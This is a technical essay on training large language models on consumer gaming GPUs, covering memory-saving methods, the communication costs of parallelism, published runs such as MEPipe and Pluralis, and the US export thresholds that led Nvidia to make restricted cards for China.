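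*Q-GaLore* (2024) goes further by storing the weights at 8 bits, which reduces the total to about 15 gigabytes, small enough for a 16-gigabyte RTX 4060 Ti. After 5.2 billion tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, was 18.83, slightly worse than the 18.09 for 8-bit Adam. But 5.2 billion tokens is under 4% of what a model this size would normally be trained on. Even this short run would take six to ten weeks at LLMQ's speeds on the newer RTX 5060 Ti.

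LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it might train one thin matrix of 4,096 by 32 and another of 32 by 4,096, and add their product to the frozen weights. Only these 262,144 numbers, 1.6% as many as in the original matrix, need gradients and optimizer data. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 235-billion-parameter model this way on eight RTX 4090s, with at least 502 gigabytes of host memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, training all its weights would take 3,760 gigabytes.

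The saving depends on starting with a model that has already been trained. The add-on can change each matrix in only 32 directions, far too few to build a language model on top of random frozen weights. A program can relax this limit by repeatedly merging the add-on into the weights and starting a new one, but this is no longer ordinary LoRA.

### Is limited VRAM a hard barrier?

LoRA is the only one of these methods that restricts gaming cards to fine-tuning. Splitting, recomputing and offloading leave the training calculation unchanged, apart from rounding and an optional one-step delay in updating the weights. Lower precision and GaLore change the calculation but still train every weight, so they allow full pretraining, though they may reduce the model's quality.

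Consumer cards can train a model too big for their VRAM, at least up to 32 billion parameters. Schultheis and Alistarh ran full training steps on a model of that size at 3,400 tokens per second, using four RTX 4090s with 96 gigabytes between them, less than a fifth of what the 16-byte rule requires. They also found that the memory shortage slows training. On one RTX 4090 at 16 bits, utilisation fell from 80% with 3 billion parameters to 59% with 14 billion, a drop of about a quarter.

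Host memory and layer size would also limit larger models. A model with 70 billion parameters would need about 540 gigabytes of host memory at LLMQ's rate per parameter, or 1,400 at Luo and colleagues' rate. A trillion-parameter model with 60 layers would average 33 gigabytes per layer at 16 bits, so a program would have to split individual layers to fit them on a gaming card.

Training time becomes the limit before memory does. The last column below gives training times estimated from LLMQ's measured 8-bit speeds, using the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter.

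| Hardware | Parameters | Tokens per second | Time for 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5060 Ti (16 GB) | 7 billion | 1,400 | 3.2 years |
| One RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 4,300 | 1 year |
| One RTX 4090 | 14 billion | 2,000 | 4.4 years |
| Four RTX 4090s | 14 billion | 7,800 | 1.1 years |
| Four RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 3,400 | 6 years |

More cards would shorten these times if they could work together efficiently. At 3,400 tokens per second, each of the four RTX 4090s does about 163 teraFLOP per second of useful work. At that rate, the 10²⁵ FLOP run from the first section would take about 18,000 cards 39 days, rather than the 50,000 cards assumed there. This lowers the number of cards an inspector would have to look for, but it doesn't make the gaming card a better substitute for an H100, which would also be faster at 8 bits. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes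 that thousands of machines training a much larger model could match the per-card speed of four cards in one machine.

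## Moving data between cards without fast links

Spreading a model over several gaming cards relieves the memory shortage, but the cards must then exchange data over PCIe. How much they exchange depends mainly on how the work is divided among them. For the same model, one common method sends over a hundred times as much data as another.

### Data, tensor and pipeline parallelism

In data parallelism, every card has its own copy of the model, and the cards communicate only once per step, to average their gradients. With eight cards, each card sends seven eighths of a full set of gradients to add them up, and the same amount again to share the results. The gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits, so each card sends 28 gigabytes. That takes 0.9 seconds at 32 gigabytes per second, the RTX 4090's PCIe speed in one direction, and 0.14 seconds at 200 gigabytes per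 second over the NVLink of an A800, which Nvidia made for China as a version of the A100 with slower links.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, so every card does part of every multiplication. The cards must combine their partial results before the next layer can use them. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues count two such exchanges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). The cards repeat these exchanges for every micro-batch, the portion of a batch they process at one time.

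Pipeline parallelism gives each card a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. A card sends only the output of its last layer to the next card, and the next card returns a gradient of the same size in the backward pass. If the model represents each token by 4,096 numbers between layers, the output for 4,096 tokens is 34 megabytes, which takes about a millisecond to send over PCIe.

The table applies these rules to an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers on eight cards. One training step covers 262,144 tokens in 64 micro-batches of 4,096.

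| Method | What a card sends | Total per step (GB) | Time at 32 GB/s (PCIe) | Time at 200 GB/s (NVLink) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 28 GB, once per step | 28 | 0.9 s | 0.14 s |
| Tensor parallelism | 7.5 GB per micro-batch | 481 | 15 s | 2.4 s |
| Pipeline parallelism | 67 MB per micro-batch | 4.3 | 0.13 s | 0.02 s |

Eight RTX 4090s running at half their peak speed would need about 19 seconds for the arithmetic in this step. Over PCIe, tensor parallelism could add almost 80% to that time, while the other two methods would add less than 5%. Luo and colleagues tested all three on RTX 4090s and call tensor parallelism over PCIe impractically slow. Narayanan and colleagues recommend using tensor parallelism only within a server, even with A100s.

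Real transfers are slower than these ideal ones. *A Quantitative Survey of Communication Optimizations in Distributed Deep Learning* (2020) describes four RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards training a 336-million-parameter model with data parallelism. Averaging the gradients took 441 milliseconds per step, and the four cards were only 1.08 times as fast as one. Small memory makes this worse because a card that can process only a little text at a time has to communicate more often, unless it accumulates gradients over several micro-batches first, as assumed in the table.

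### Pipeline bubbles

Pipelines send little data between cards but leave some of them idle. In an eight-card pipeline, the last card is idle until the first micro-batch has passed through the other seven, and the first card finishes its forward work while the others are still busy. Engineers call this idle time the pipeline bubble.

If every stage takes equally long, S stages need M + S − 1 turns to process M micro-batches, and each card works during M of those turns. The idle share is therefore

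(S − 1) / (M + S − 1).

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, each card is idle for 7 of 39 turns, or 18% of the time. With 64 micro-batches, as in the table, this falls to 10%. Each card is still idle for about two seconds per step, far longer than the 0.13 seconds spent on transfers. Narayanan and colleagues divide idle time by working time instead of total time, so they would report 22% rather than 18% for the 32-micro-batch case.

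Cards spend less time idle while the pipeline fills and empties if each one takes two separate blocks of layers, such as layers 1–2 and 9–10, instead of layers 1–4. Each turn is then half as long, so the pipeline fills and empties in half the time, but the cards have to send twice as much data.

Shorter stages are harder to balance, though, and all the other stages have to wait for the slowest one. The imbalance usually comes from the language-model head, the final matrix used to score every word in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the head has about 2.4 times as many weights as an ordinary layer. Luo and colleagues found that existing scheduling methods left cards idle for up to 30% of the time with this model.

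### Mobius

The data-parallel figures in the table also assume that each card can hold the whole model. The third stage of ZeRO removes that requirement, but each card then has to collect every layer's weights twice per micro-batch. If each card processes 8 of the 64 micro-batches, it receives 224 gigabytes of weights per step.

*Mobius* (Feng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on gaming servers with RTX 3090 Ti cards, whose data had to pass through the host at 16 gigabytes per second. DeepSpeed, a widely used training program that combines ZeRO with offloading, spent about 70% of its time on communication and moved 7.3 times as much data as the model contained.

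Mobius combines offloading with a pipeline, so each card loads its stages from host memory. The cards exchange only activations and their gradients between stages, which reduced the traffic to 1.8 times the model's size. Mobius also assigns neighbouring stages to cards that don't share a connection to the CPU, so their transfers compete less for bandwidth.

Feng and colleagues report that Mobius made training 3.8 to 5.1 times faster. Removing 70% of the running time would make training only 3.3 times faster, so either communication took a larger share in those tests or Mobius also saved time elsewhere.

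### RoundPipe

Mobius still ties each stage to one card. Luo and colleagues realised this was unnecessary, because a card that loads its weights from host memory can load any stage as easily as its own. Their program, RoundPipe, gives each stage to the next card in rotation. One card might run layers 1 to 3 on a group of micro-batches and write the results to host memory. The next card then reads them and runs layers 4 to 6. After the last forward stage, the rotation continues with the backward stages, then with the next group of micro-batches.

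This lets RoundPipe divide the model more evenly, because the number of stages no longer has to be a multiple of the number of cards. The backward pass through a layer, including recomputing its activations, takes about three times as long as the forward pass, so RoundPipe typically puts three layers in a forward stage and one in a backward stage. With the optional one-update delay, the rotation also continues from one step to the next without a pause. In simulations based on measured layer times, this kept the bubble below 4.5%.

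Loading all these weights could congest the PCIe links. RoundPipe splits the weights into pieces and sends them in the gaps between activations, which are more urgent because the next stage needs them to start. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this made training 1.34 times as fast as loading the weights without overlap.

The main test used a server with eight RTX 4090s and another with eight A800s. Each server had 800 gigabytes of host memory available. On the RTX 4090s, RoundPipe trained models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters at 1.48 to 2.16 times the speed of the best existing program. Without the one-update delay, it was 1.15 to 1.63 times as fast. The RTX 4090s with RoundPipe reached at least 76% of the speed of existing programs on the A800s. Since the gaming server cost $2.32 an hour and the A800 server $8.16, the gaming server processed at least 2.7 times as many tokens per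 dollar.

The 76% figure reflects differences in software as well as cards. RoundPipe also ran up to 1.47 times as fast as existing programs on the A800s, so with the same software the RTX 4090s might run at as little as 52% of the A800s' speed. That is almost exactly the ratio of the cards' peak training speeds, which suggests that the gaming cards lost very little speed to their slow links.

But this was fine-tuning inside one server. Luo and colleagues updated all the weights for models up to 32 billion parameters. That takes the same arithmetic per step as pretraining, so the speed should carry over, but pretraining needs far more steps. At half their peak speed, eight RTX 4090s would take four and a half months to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter, and about six years for a 32-billion-parameter model. The speed tests averaged only ten steps each, so they don't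 show how good a model would be after a long run.

More servers would shorten these times, but RoundPipe depends on all the cards sharing one host memory. Luo and colleagues suggest putting a copy of the model in each server or dividing its layers between servers, but they didn't test either approach.

### Leaving the server

Each server in Narayanan and colleagues' cluster had eight A100s and eight 200-gigabit-per-second network cards, which together could send 200 gigabytes per second. The cards used InfiniBand, a network designed for computer clusters that copies data between machines' memories with little work for the CPUs.

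Ethernet can support large-model training with suitable equipment, and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model over it. Transfers slow down when the network card is slow or the software makes the CPU handle each one. Gaming cards have a further disadvantage because Nvidia supports direct transfers between a GPU and a network card only on its professional and data-centre products, so data from a GeForce card has to go through host memory first.

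Suppose many servers, each with eight RTX 4090s, train copies of the 8-billion-parameter model. After averaging gradients internally, each server must send about 32 gigabytes to the others. This takes 0.16 seconds at the speed of the A100 cluster's network, 2.6 seconds with a single 100-gigabit network card and 26 seconds with a 10-gigabit card. The arithmetic in each step takes 19 seconds, so the delay with the 100-gigabit card is tolerable, but the 10-gigabit card would more than double the length of a step.

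Pipelines work better over slow networks. Rao (2026), in *Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC*, connected two machines with two GPUs each over ordinary internet protocols, at sites up to 103 milliseconds apart. When the machines were far apart, putting one pipeline stage on each machine and splitting the layers between its two GPUs worked best. With both machines at one site, this method achieved 8.7 teraFLOP per second on one model, compared with 4.8 for data parallelism. The GPUs were older workstation and data-centre models, and the language models had under a billion parameters.

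Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another kind of traffic. Each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, or experts. If the experts are on different cards, every card has to send tokens to many others and get the results back. *Piper* (2026) measured this exchange on 2 to 64 GPUs and found that bandwidth fell sharply once the exchange involved more than one server.

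### Too many cards for one batch

With hundreds or thousands of cards, communication becomes a bottleneck again even if the network is no slower. The cards share one batch, and once that batch reaches a certain size, adding more text hardly improves each update. Adding cards therefore leaves less text for each one, but each server still has to send a full set of gradients.

If the 8-billion-parameter run uses 4 million tokens per step, splitting them across 16 gaming servers gives each server the 262,144 tokens assumed so far. With 256 servers, or 2,048 cards, each server gets only 16,384 tokens. The arithmetic then takes 1.2 seconds, but exchanging gradients over a 100-gigabit connection still takes 2.6 seconds. Programs can start sending gradients before the backward pass finishes, but even if communication and computation overlapped perfectly, the cards would be idle more than half the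 time.

A pipeline needs many micro-batches to keep its bubble, or idle time, small, and these must come from the same limited supply of text. For a larger model, engineers might arrange the 2,048 cards as 32 pipelines of 64 stages. Four million tokens make 1,024 micro-batches of 4,096 tokens, or 32 per pipeline. By the bubble formula, the cards would be idle 66% of the time. Smaller micro-batches would reduce the idle time, but each card would do less work for every set of weights it loads.

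Accelerators with fast networks have the same problem. Narayanan and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter model with the third stage of ZeRO and a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences. Going from 384 to 1,536 A100s cut the estimated training time only from 90 days to 74. With a careful combination of all three kinds of parallelism, the same increase cut it from 84 days to 23, but this method used tensor parallelism inside each server, which needs NVLink.

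### Synchronising rarely

DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets workers communicate much less often. Each worker, which may be one card or a whole cluster, trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps, then calculates how much its weights have changed since the last exchange. The workers average these changes, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared model. Each worker then continues training from the updated model.

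*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives an example of training over the internet in which workers that synchronise after every step spend only 6.25% of their time computing. Synchronising every 500 steps, or about every 33 minutes, raises that share to over 97%. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), 16 workers on separate machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 1.26 to 1.46 gigabits per second of bandwidth each, roughly the speed of a fast home connection.

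Infrequent synchronisation changes the training because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. In the original *DiLoCo* (2023) experiments, eight workers synchronising every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of data. A single worker making eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. The workers started from a model already trained for 24,000 steps. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), a replication using a 150-million-parameter model, found that adding workers didn't speed up the early part of training as data parallelism would.

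*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that quality falls as workers train for longer between exchanges. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), perplexity with two workers rose from 34.13 when they exchanged every step to 35.35 when they exchanged every 128 steps and 36.37 at every 512. The pattern was less consistent with four workers, where exchanging every 128 steps gave a slightly better result than exchanging every step.

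The workers still have to wait for one another at each exchange, so a breakdown in one can delay the rest. If each card fails once a year, a cluster of 1,000 has a failure about every nine hours, and a cluster of 50,000 about every ten minutes. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, uses this failure rate in a simulation of 150,000 chips. When the whole run stopped at each failure, it did useful work 72% of the time. Letting the healthy chips continue after a short interruption raised this to 88%, and dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised it to 98%. The team considers one failure per chip per year pessimistic, but it may be realistic for gaming cards running constantly in improvised servers.

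In Google's version, a central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, so a broken group doesn't delay the others. With eight groups of Google's TPU accelerators, it matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Other variants avoid exchanges that involve every worker at once. *NoLoCo* (2025) eliminates them because they become too slow with many participants, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces them with partial exchanges because a failed exchange can destabilise training.

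DiLoCo doesn't reduce the memory each worker needs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would train a model with about 290 billion parameters. RoundPipe uses 20 bytes of host memory per parameter, so one copy would take 5.8 terabytes and need eight servers like the ones in its test. Each worker would then be a group of 64 gaming cards, with a pipeline running between its servers.

The 18,000 RTX 4090s estimated in the previous section would form about 280 such groups. With a 10-gigabit network card in each server, exchanging weights every 500 steps would take only about two minutes after roughly six hours of computing. The number of groups is a harder problem. The experiments described above mostly used between 2 and 16 workers, and quality tends to fall as workers are added, so they give little idea of how good a model trained by 280 would be.

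## Published training runs on gaming cards

The largest cluster of gaming cards in a published experiment had 64 RTX 4090s, and each training test on it lasted only minutes. The largest complete training run known to have relied only on gaming cards used four RTX 4090s and about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Some larger runs included gaming cards, but their organisers also used data-centre accelerators or haven't published a full list of the hardware.

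People also use "training" loosely. In March 2024, the developers of a new program announced that it could "efficiently train a 70b large language model" on a desktop computer with two RTX 3090s or 4090s. Willison (2024) pointed out that this meant fine-tuning an existing model. The program compressed the model's weights to 35 gigabytes and split them between the two cards. Some papers report only speed tests, which stop after a few training steps. Luo and colleagues' RoundPipe results come from such tests.

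### Complete runs in one computer

Besides the 10-billion-token LLMQ run described earlier, Schultheis and Alistarh trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 30 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. They completed both runs on four RTX 4090s. At the 71,000 tokens per second they measured for a model this size, the longer run would take about five days.

They did the longer run only at 8 bits because of the time involved, so there is no 16-bit run to compare it with. They also estimate that the same four cards could train this model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks.

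Their fine-tuning tests used larger models and school mathematics problems. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters went from solving 6% of the problems to about 36%. Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters went from 14% to over 80%, but before fine-tuning it could solve 84% when the prompt included five worked examples. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught Qwen to answer without examples rather than much new mathematics.

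LLMQ's speed on gaming cards depends heavily on how it moves data between them. With Nvidia's standard communication library, four RTX 4090s trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 4,300 tokens per second. Moving the data with the cards' dedicated copying circuits raised this to 7,800. On four L40S data-centre cards, the same change raised the speed only from 9,500 to 9,900. Tests that use standard software can therefore greatly understate how fast gaming cards can train models.

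Individuals have trained models from scratch too. In *nanochat-d24-base-champion*, Bl4ckd09 reports training a 910-million-parameter model for about 465 hours on one RTX 4070, a cheaper card with 12 gigabytes of memory. At its full 16-bit speed, the card could have done at most about 10²⁰ FLOP in that time.

### MEPipe's 64 cards

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) built the 64-card cluster described in *MEPipe* from eight servers connected by 100-gigabit InfiniBand. Most of the team worked at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large models, sponsored the computing. The team tested versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

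They used pipeline parallelism because it sends little data between cards, but an ordinary pipeline needs a lot of memory. With eight stages, the first card processes eight sequences of text before the first gradient comes back, so it has to keep its activations for all eight.

MEPipe cuts each sequence into slices. A sequence of 4,096 tokens might become four slices of 1,024. In a language model like Llama, no token depends on the tokens after it, so the first card can process one slice and pass its output to the next card before starting the next slice. Each card keeps some data from the earlier slices because later tokens depend on them.

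Once the last card has processed a whole sequence, the backward pass starts at that sequence's final slice and works towards its beginning. Each card alternates between a forward pass on a slice of a newer sequence and a backward pass on a slice of an older one. After finishing a slice's backward pass, the card can delete that slice's activations. With eight stages and four slices per sequence, the first card holds activations for at most 11 slices, or fewer than three full sequences. An earlier system, TeraPipe, also used slices, but it finished all the forward passes before starting any backward pass, so it had to keep the activations for the whole batch.

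Slicing also reduces idle time, because the second card can start as soon as it receives the first slice. In the test with 13 billion parameters, the 64 cards formed eight pipelines, each processing 16 sequences per step. The bubble formula from the previous section gives an idle time per card of 30% with whole sequences and 10% with four slices per sequence.

Very small slices are inefficient, though. Cutting each sequence into eight slices made the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model run 12.6% slower. Later slices also take longer because their tokens attend to more preceding text. MEPipe fills the resulting idle time by calculating weight gradients, which no other card needs straight away. This made training 9.4% faster.

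For the model with 13 billion parameters, each step took 5.9 seconds and each card did 116 teraFLOP per second of useful work. Sun and colleagues report this as 35% utilisation, but they calculate it from the peak for 16-bit accumulation. They trained with 32-bit accumulation, which has half that peak, so utilisation was about 70%.

Sun and colleagues also tested 32 A100s, which took 6.1 seconds per step at 71% utilisation. The gaming cards therefore reached about the same share of their peak speed as the A100s, despite a much slower network. An A100 server cost $150,000 and an RTX 4090 server $30,000, so the gaming cluster did the same work for 40% of the price. It used more electricity, but they calculate that the extra cost would take about 24 years to cancel out the saving.

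Each test lasted only 100 steps, which for the 13-billion-parameter model took about ten minutes and covered 52 million tokens. That is far too little training to show whether the cluster could produce a good model. At the measured speeds, training on 20 tokens per parameter would take 34 days for the 13-billion-parameter model and about eight months for the 34-billion one.

Sun and colleagues imitated larger clusters by giving the 64 cards less text per step. With 32 sequences instead of 128, each card had as much work as in a 2,048-card cluster sharing a batch of 1,024 sequences. According to the bubble formula, MEPipe's idle time then rises from 10% to 30%, so each card does about 23% less useful work. An ordinary pipeline with the same number of stages would be idle 64% of the time.

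The simulation leaves out the extra network traffic and failures that occur in a real cluster of 2,048 cards. Sun and colleagues estimate that a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s would lose less than 5% of its time to failures, but this estimate is based on the failure rate of A100s.

### Two sites with a slow connection

Lim, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Model Training in Multi-cluster Environments with Consumer-grade GPUs*, tested a much slower network. They combined four RTX 4090s and two RTX 3090s with four V100 data-centre accelerators, and limited the connection between the two groups to imitate a long-distance link averaging 116 megabits per second.

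The program StellaTrain sends only the largest gradients, sometimes fewer than 1% of them. It also lets most layers use gradients one step old, so the cards can keep working during the transfer. StellaTrain changes how much it sends and how much data each card processes as the connection speeds up or slows down.

StellaTrain trained image-recognition models up to 104 times as fast as ordinary data parallelism, but the ordinary program sent every gradient uncompressed, which makes little sense on such a slow connection. StellaTrain was 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the best alternative that also compressed gradients.

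Its largest model had only 139 million parameters. Lim and colleagues also fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on eight gaming cards in four machines, over a one-gigabit connection. This was 53% faster than a single machine with two RTX 4090s. Some of the other cards were older and slower, but 53% is still a small gain from adding three machines. An 8-billion-parameter model would have about 65 times as many gradients to send.

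### Volunteers and decentralised training

Volunteers were pooling GPUs over the internet before ChatGPT existed. Hivemind, a program first released in 2020, helps computers find one another and average their gradients even when some disconnect. Petals, a later project built on Hivemind, let each volunteer host a few layers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model. Some volunteers used gaming cards, but Petals was for running and fine-tuning BLOOM, which a research group had already trained on A100s.

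"Decentralised training" can also refer to large companies' plans to link their own data centres, which Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) distinguishes from training over the internet. Even when strangers pool their computers, those computers may contain rented accelerators.

The training method affects which hardware participants can use. Hugging Face (2025) describes Prime Intellect's method as data-parallel, Pluralis's as model-parallel and Nous Research's as based on compression. In data parallelism, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model. By the 16-byte rule, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes, which fits easily in a server with eight H100s but not on a gaming card.

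Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from late 2024, was trained on H100 servers. Nous Research used hardware from cloud and data-centre companies to train a 15-billion-parameter model. Participants in a 72-billion-parameter run organised by the decentralised project Templar reportedly used servers with eight B200s each. These runs show that training over the internet can work, but not that it can work on gaming cards.

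Pluralis divides the model's layers among participants, so each card needs to hold only a few. Its first public run, Node0, trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model for just over three weeks in 2025 (Snewin, *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*). Without compression, sending the activations for one 4,096-token sequence to the next group of layers would have taken five seconds at 100 megabits per second. Pluralis changed the model's structure so that the activations could be compressed by a factor of about 100, which cut the time to 0.05 seconds.

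Participants also kept disconnecting. Sometimes a card could average gradients with only 10% of the other cards working on the same layers. The program kept training, let the copies of the weights drift apart, and averaged some of the weights every five steps to bring the copies closer again. According to Snewin, the model's error still followed that of a comparison run in a conventional cluster.

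Node0 involved more than 1,700 GPUs but did little computation for that number. Processing 36.6 billion tokens took about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which eight RTX 4090s could do in three weeks at the speed Sun and colleagues measured for MEPipe on a model of similar size. Node0 used about 200 times as many GPUs, but many may have taken part only briefly, so the comparison doesn't show how fast each one ran. Only 78 of the 303 participants contributed more than 10¹⁸ FLOP, which would take one RTX 4090 about two and a half hours at MEPipe's speed.

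It is also unclear how many of these GPUs were gaming cards. Snewin calls them "consumer-grade" but doesn't list the models, and one of the two examples in the post is the T4, a data-centre card. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron, lists the A100 and H100 alongside the RTX 4090 as suitable hardware for joining the run. Rao uses the term "commodity GPUs" just as loosely, for workstation and data-centre cards.

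Pluralis has since trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 531.8 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* says its runs combine gaming cards in people's homes with computers rented from cloud companies and smaller operators. backlist's *Pluralis is training an open model on consumer GPUs*, a short entry on a link-sharing site, mentions RTX 4090s and 5090s as well as non-gaming L40S and RTX 6000-class cards.

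Volunteers provided only a small part of the computing power for the 8-billion-parameter run. At one point, Pluralis reported that it operated 92% of the total itself. The whole network had the peak speed of about 29 H100s. Its utilisation was 20.5%, compared with the 40% Pluralis cites for eight H100s training a similar model.

### The runs compared with GPT-4

Most of the FLOP totals below are 6 times parameters times tokens. The nanochat figure is an upper limit based on the card's peak speed. MEPipe's utilisation is calculated relative to the card's peak speed with 32-bit accumulation, and LLMQ's utilisation comes from a separate speed test with a model of the same size.

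| Run | Date | Hardware | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Total FLOP | Utilisation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StellaTrain, GPT-2 | 2024 | 4 RTX 4090, 2 RTX 3090, 2 RTX 2080 Ti | 0.12 | about 0.1 | about 10¹⁷ | not reported | fine-tuning |
| MEPipe | 2025 | 64 RTX 4090 | 13 | 0.05 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 70% | speed test |
| MEPipe | 2025 | 64 RTX 4090 | 34 | 0.05 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 61% | speed test |
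| nanochat | undated | 1 RTX 4070 | 0.91 | not reported | at most 10²⁰ | not reported | pretraining |
| LLMQ | 2025 | 4 RTX 4090 | 1.5 | 10 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 60% | pretraining |
| LLMQ | 2025 | 4 RTX 4090 | 1.5 | 30 | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 60% | pretraining |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | over 1,700 GPUs, models not listed | 7.5 | 36.6 | 1.6 × 10²¹ | not reported | pretraining |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | mixed, 92% run by Pluralis at one point | 8 | 531.8 | 2.6 × 10²² | 20.5% at one point | pretraining |
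| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | mixed | 13 | 62.4 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | not reported | pretraining, as a systems test |

Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. That is about 74,000 times as much as LLMQ's longer run, the largest in the table that clearly used only gaming cards, and about 780 times as much as the Pluralis-8B run, which used mixed hardware.

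But much of the gap exists because people have used the cards only briefly. If MEPipe's 64 cards had run at their measured speed for a year, they would have done about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, just over 1% of GPT-4's total.

### Does scaling fail, or do people buy better chips?

Nobody has published a larger run, perhaps because pooled gaming cards stop working well together. For cards spread across the internet, that is probably much of the reason. Node0 needed heavy compression and constant repairs to do the work of a single gaming server, and Pluralis ended up operating most of the later network itself.

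Inside one building, however, MEPipe's RTX 4090s had almost the same utilisation as A100s, at least up to 64 cards. A test imitating 2,048 cards suggests that efficiency would fall but not collapse at that scale, although it leaves out the larger network, which could be the hardest part.

The other common explanation is that anyone who can afford a large run buys better chips. This fits how the industry behaves. For example, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* predicts that developers will build enormous single data centres before they spread training across many sites. But if RTX 4090 servers did the same work for 40% of the price, it is odd that rich companies didn't buy them.

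The A100 must therefore have had advantages that a ten-minute speed test doesn't measure. Nvidia's licence, the extra space and power, and the difficulty of buying thousands of gaming cards would matter to a company. Engineers' time would matter too, since both MEPipe and LLMQ needed specially written software.

There may also be little demand for such runs. MEPipe's cluster could have trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens in about a month. Meta trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two trillion tokens and lets people download it. Someone with 64 gaming cards would usually get a better model by fine-tuning Meta's than by training one from scratch. A government training a forbidden model in secret would have different reasons for using gaming cards, and it wouldn't publish the results.

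A direct test would be to train the same model with the same total batch size on 64, 512 and 2,048 RTX 4090s, then repeat this with A100s. If useful speed per card fell much more on the RTX 4090s as cards were added, that would be strong evidence of a scaling problem. At least one of the runs should last several weeks, to show how much time is lost to breakdowns and memory errors.

Buyers with plenty of money but too few accelerators would also provide useful evidence. US export controls have put many Chinese companies in roughly this position. If such buyers build large gaming-card clusters for pretraining, other companies probably avoid them by choice. If they own thousands of gaming cards but use them only for inference and small jobs, while paying high prices for accelerators to train on, scaling is probably a serious obstacle.

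## Export thresholds and the cards made for China

The US controls that leave Chinese companies short of accelerators are much looser on gaming cards. A card sold for games can normally go to China without a licence if it scores below 4,800 on an official measure of speed. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 score higher, so Nvidia has made three restricted versions for China: the RTX 4090D, RTX 5090D and RTX 5090D V2. All three score within 2% of the limit.

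### How the score works

The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it is multiplying. The RTX 4090 peaks at 660.6 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 660.6 × 8, or 5,285. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* gives 5,280, based on a rounded speed. At 16 bits the card peaks at 330.3 trillion, which also gives a TPP of 5,285. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so a chip tends to score about the same at every precision. If the scores differ, the highest one counts, excluding speeds that depend on matrices with many zeros.

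Taking the highest score makes gaming cards look better at training than they are. The official scores for the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 come from a faster mode than the 32-bit accumulation that training normally needs. With 32-bit accumulation, the cards would score 2,643 and 3,352. One H100 has the same TPP as 2.4 RTX 5090s but trains as fast as 4.7 of them.

The RTX 5090's TPP is 6,704. For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, a figure that includes the doubling for matrices with many zeros. Halving it to remove the doubling, then multiplying by the bit width of 4, gives a TPP of 4,750. The RTX 4090D has the same maximum clock speed as the RTX 4090 but has 14,592 of the chip's general arithmetic units switched on instead of 16,384, which reduces the TPP from 5,285 to about 4,707.

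### The October 2023 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Those rules covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with chips such as the A800, whose slower links kept it outside the rules. BIS then dropped link speed from the test, as CSET explains.

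The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), took effect on 17 November 2023. It controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The A100, at 4,992, is just above this threshold. An exporter needs a licence to send a controlled chip to China, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, meaning it normally refuses them.

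A speed limit alone would let a buyer get the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. National Law Review (2023) explains that BIS added a limit on performance density to prevent this. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 goes into the same strict category as an H100. At that density, a chip would need an area of 811 square millimetres to reach the speed limit of 4,800 TPP, which is almost exactly the size of the H100. The density limit covers smaller chips that would exceed the speed limit if they were made that large.

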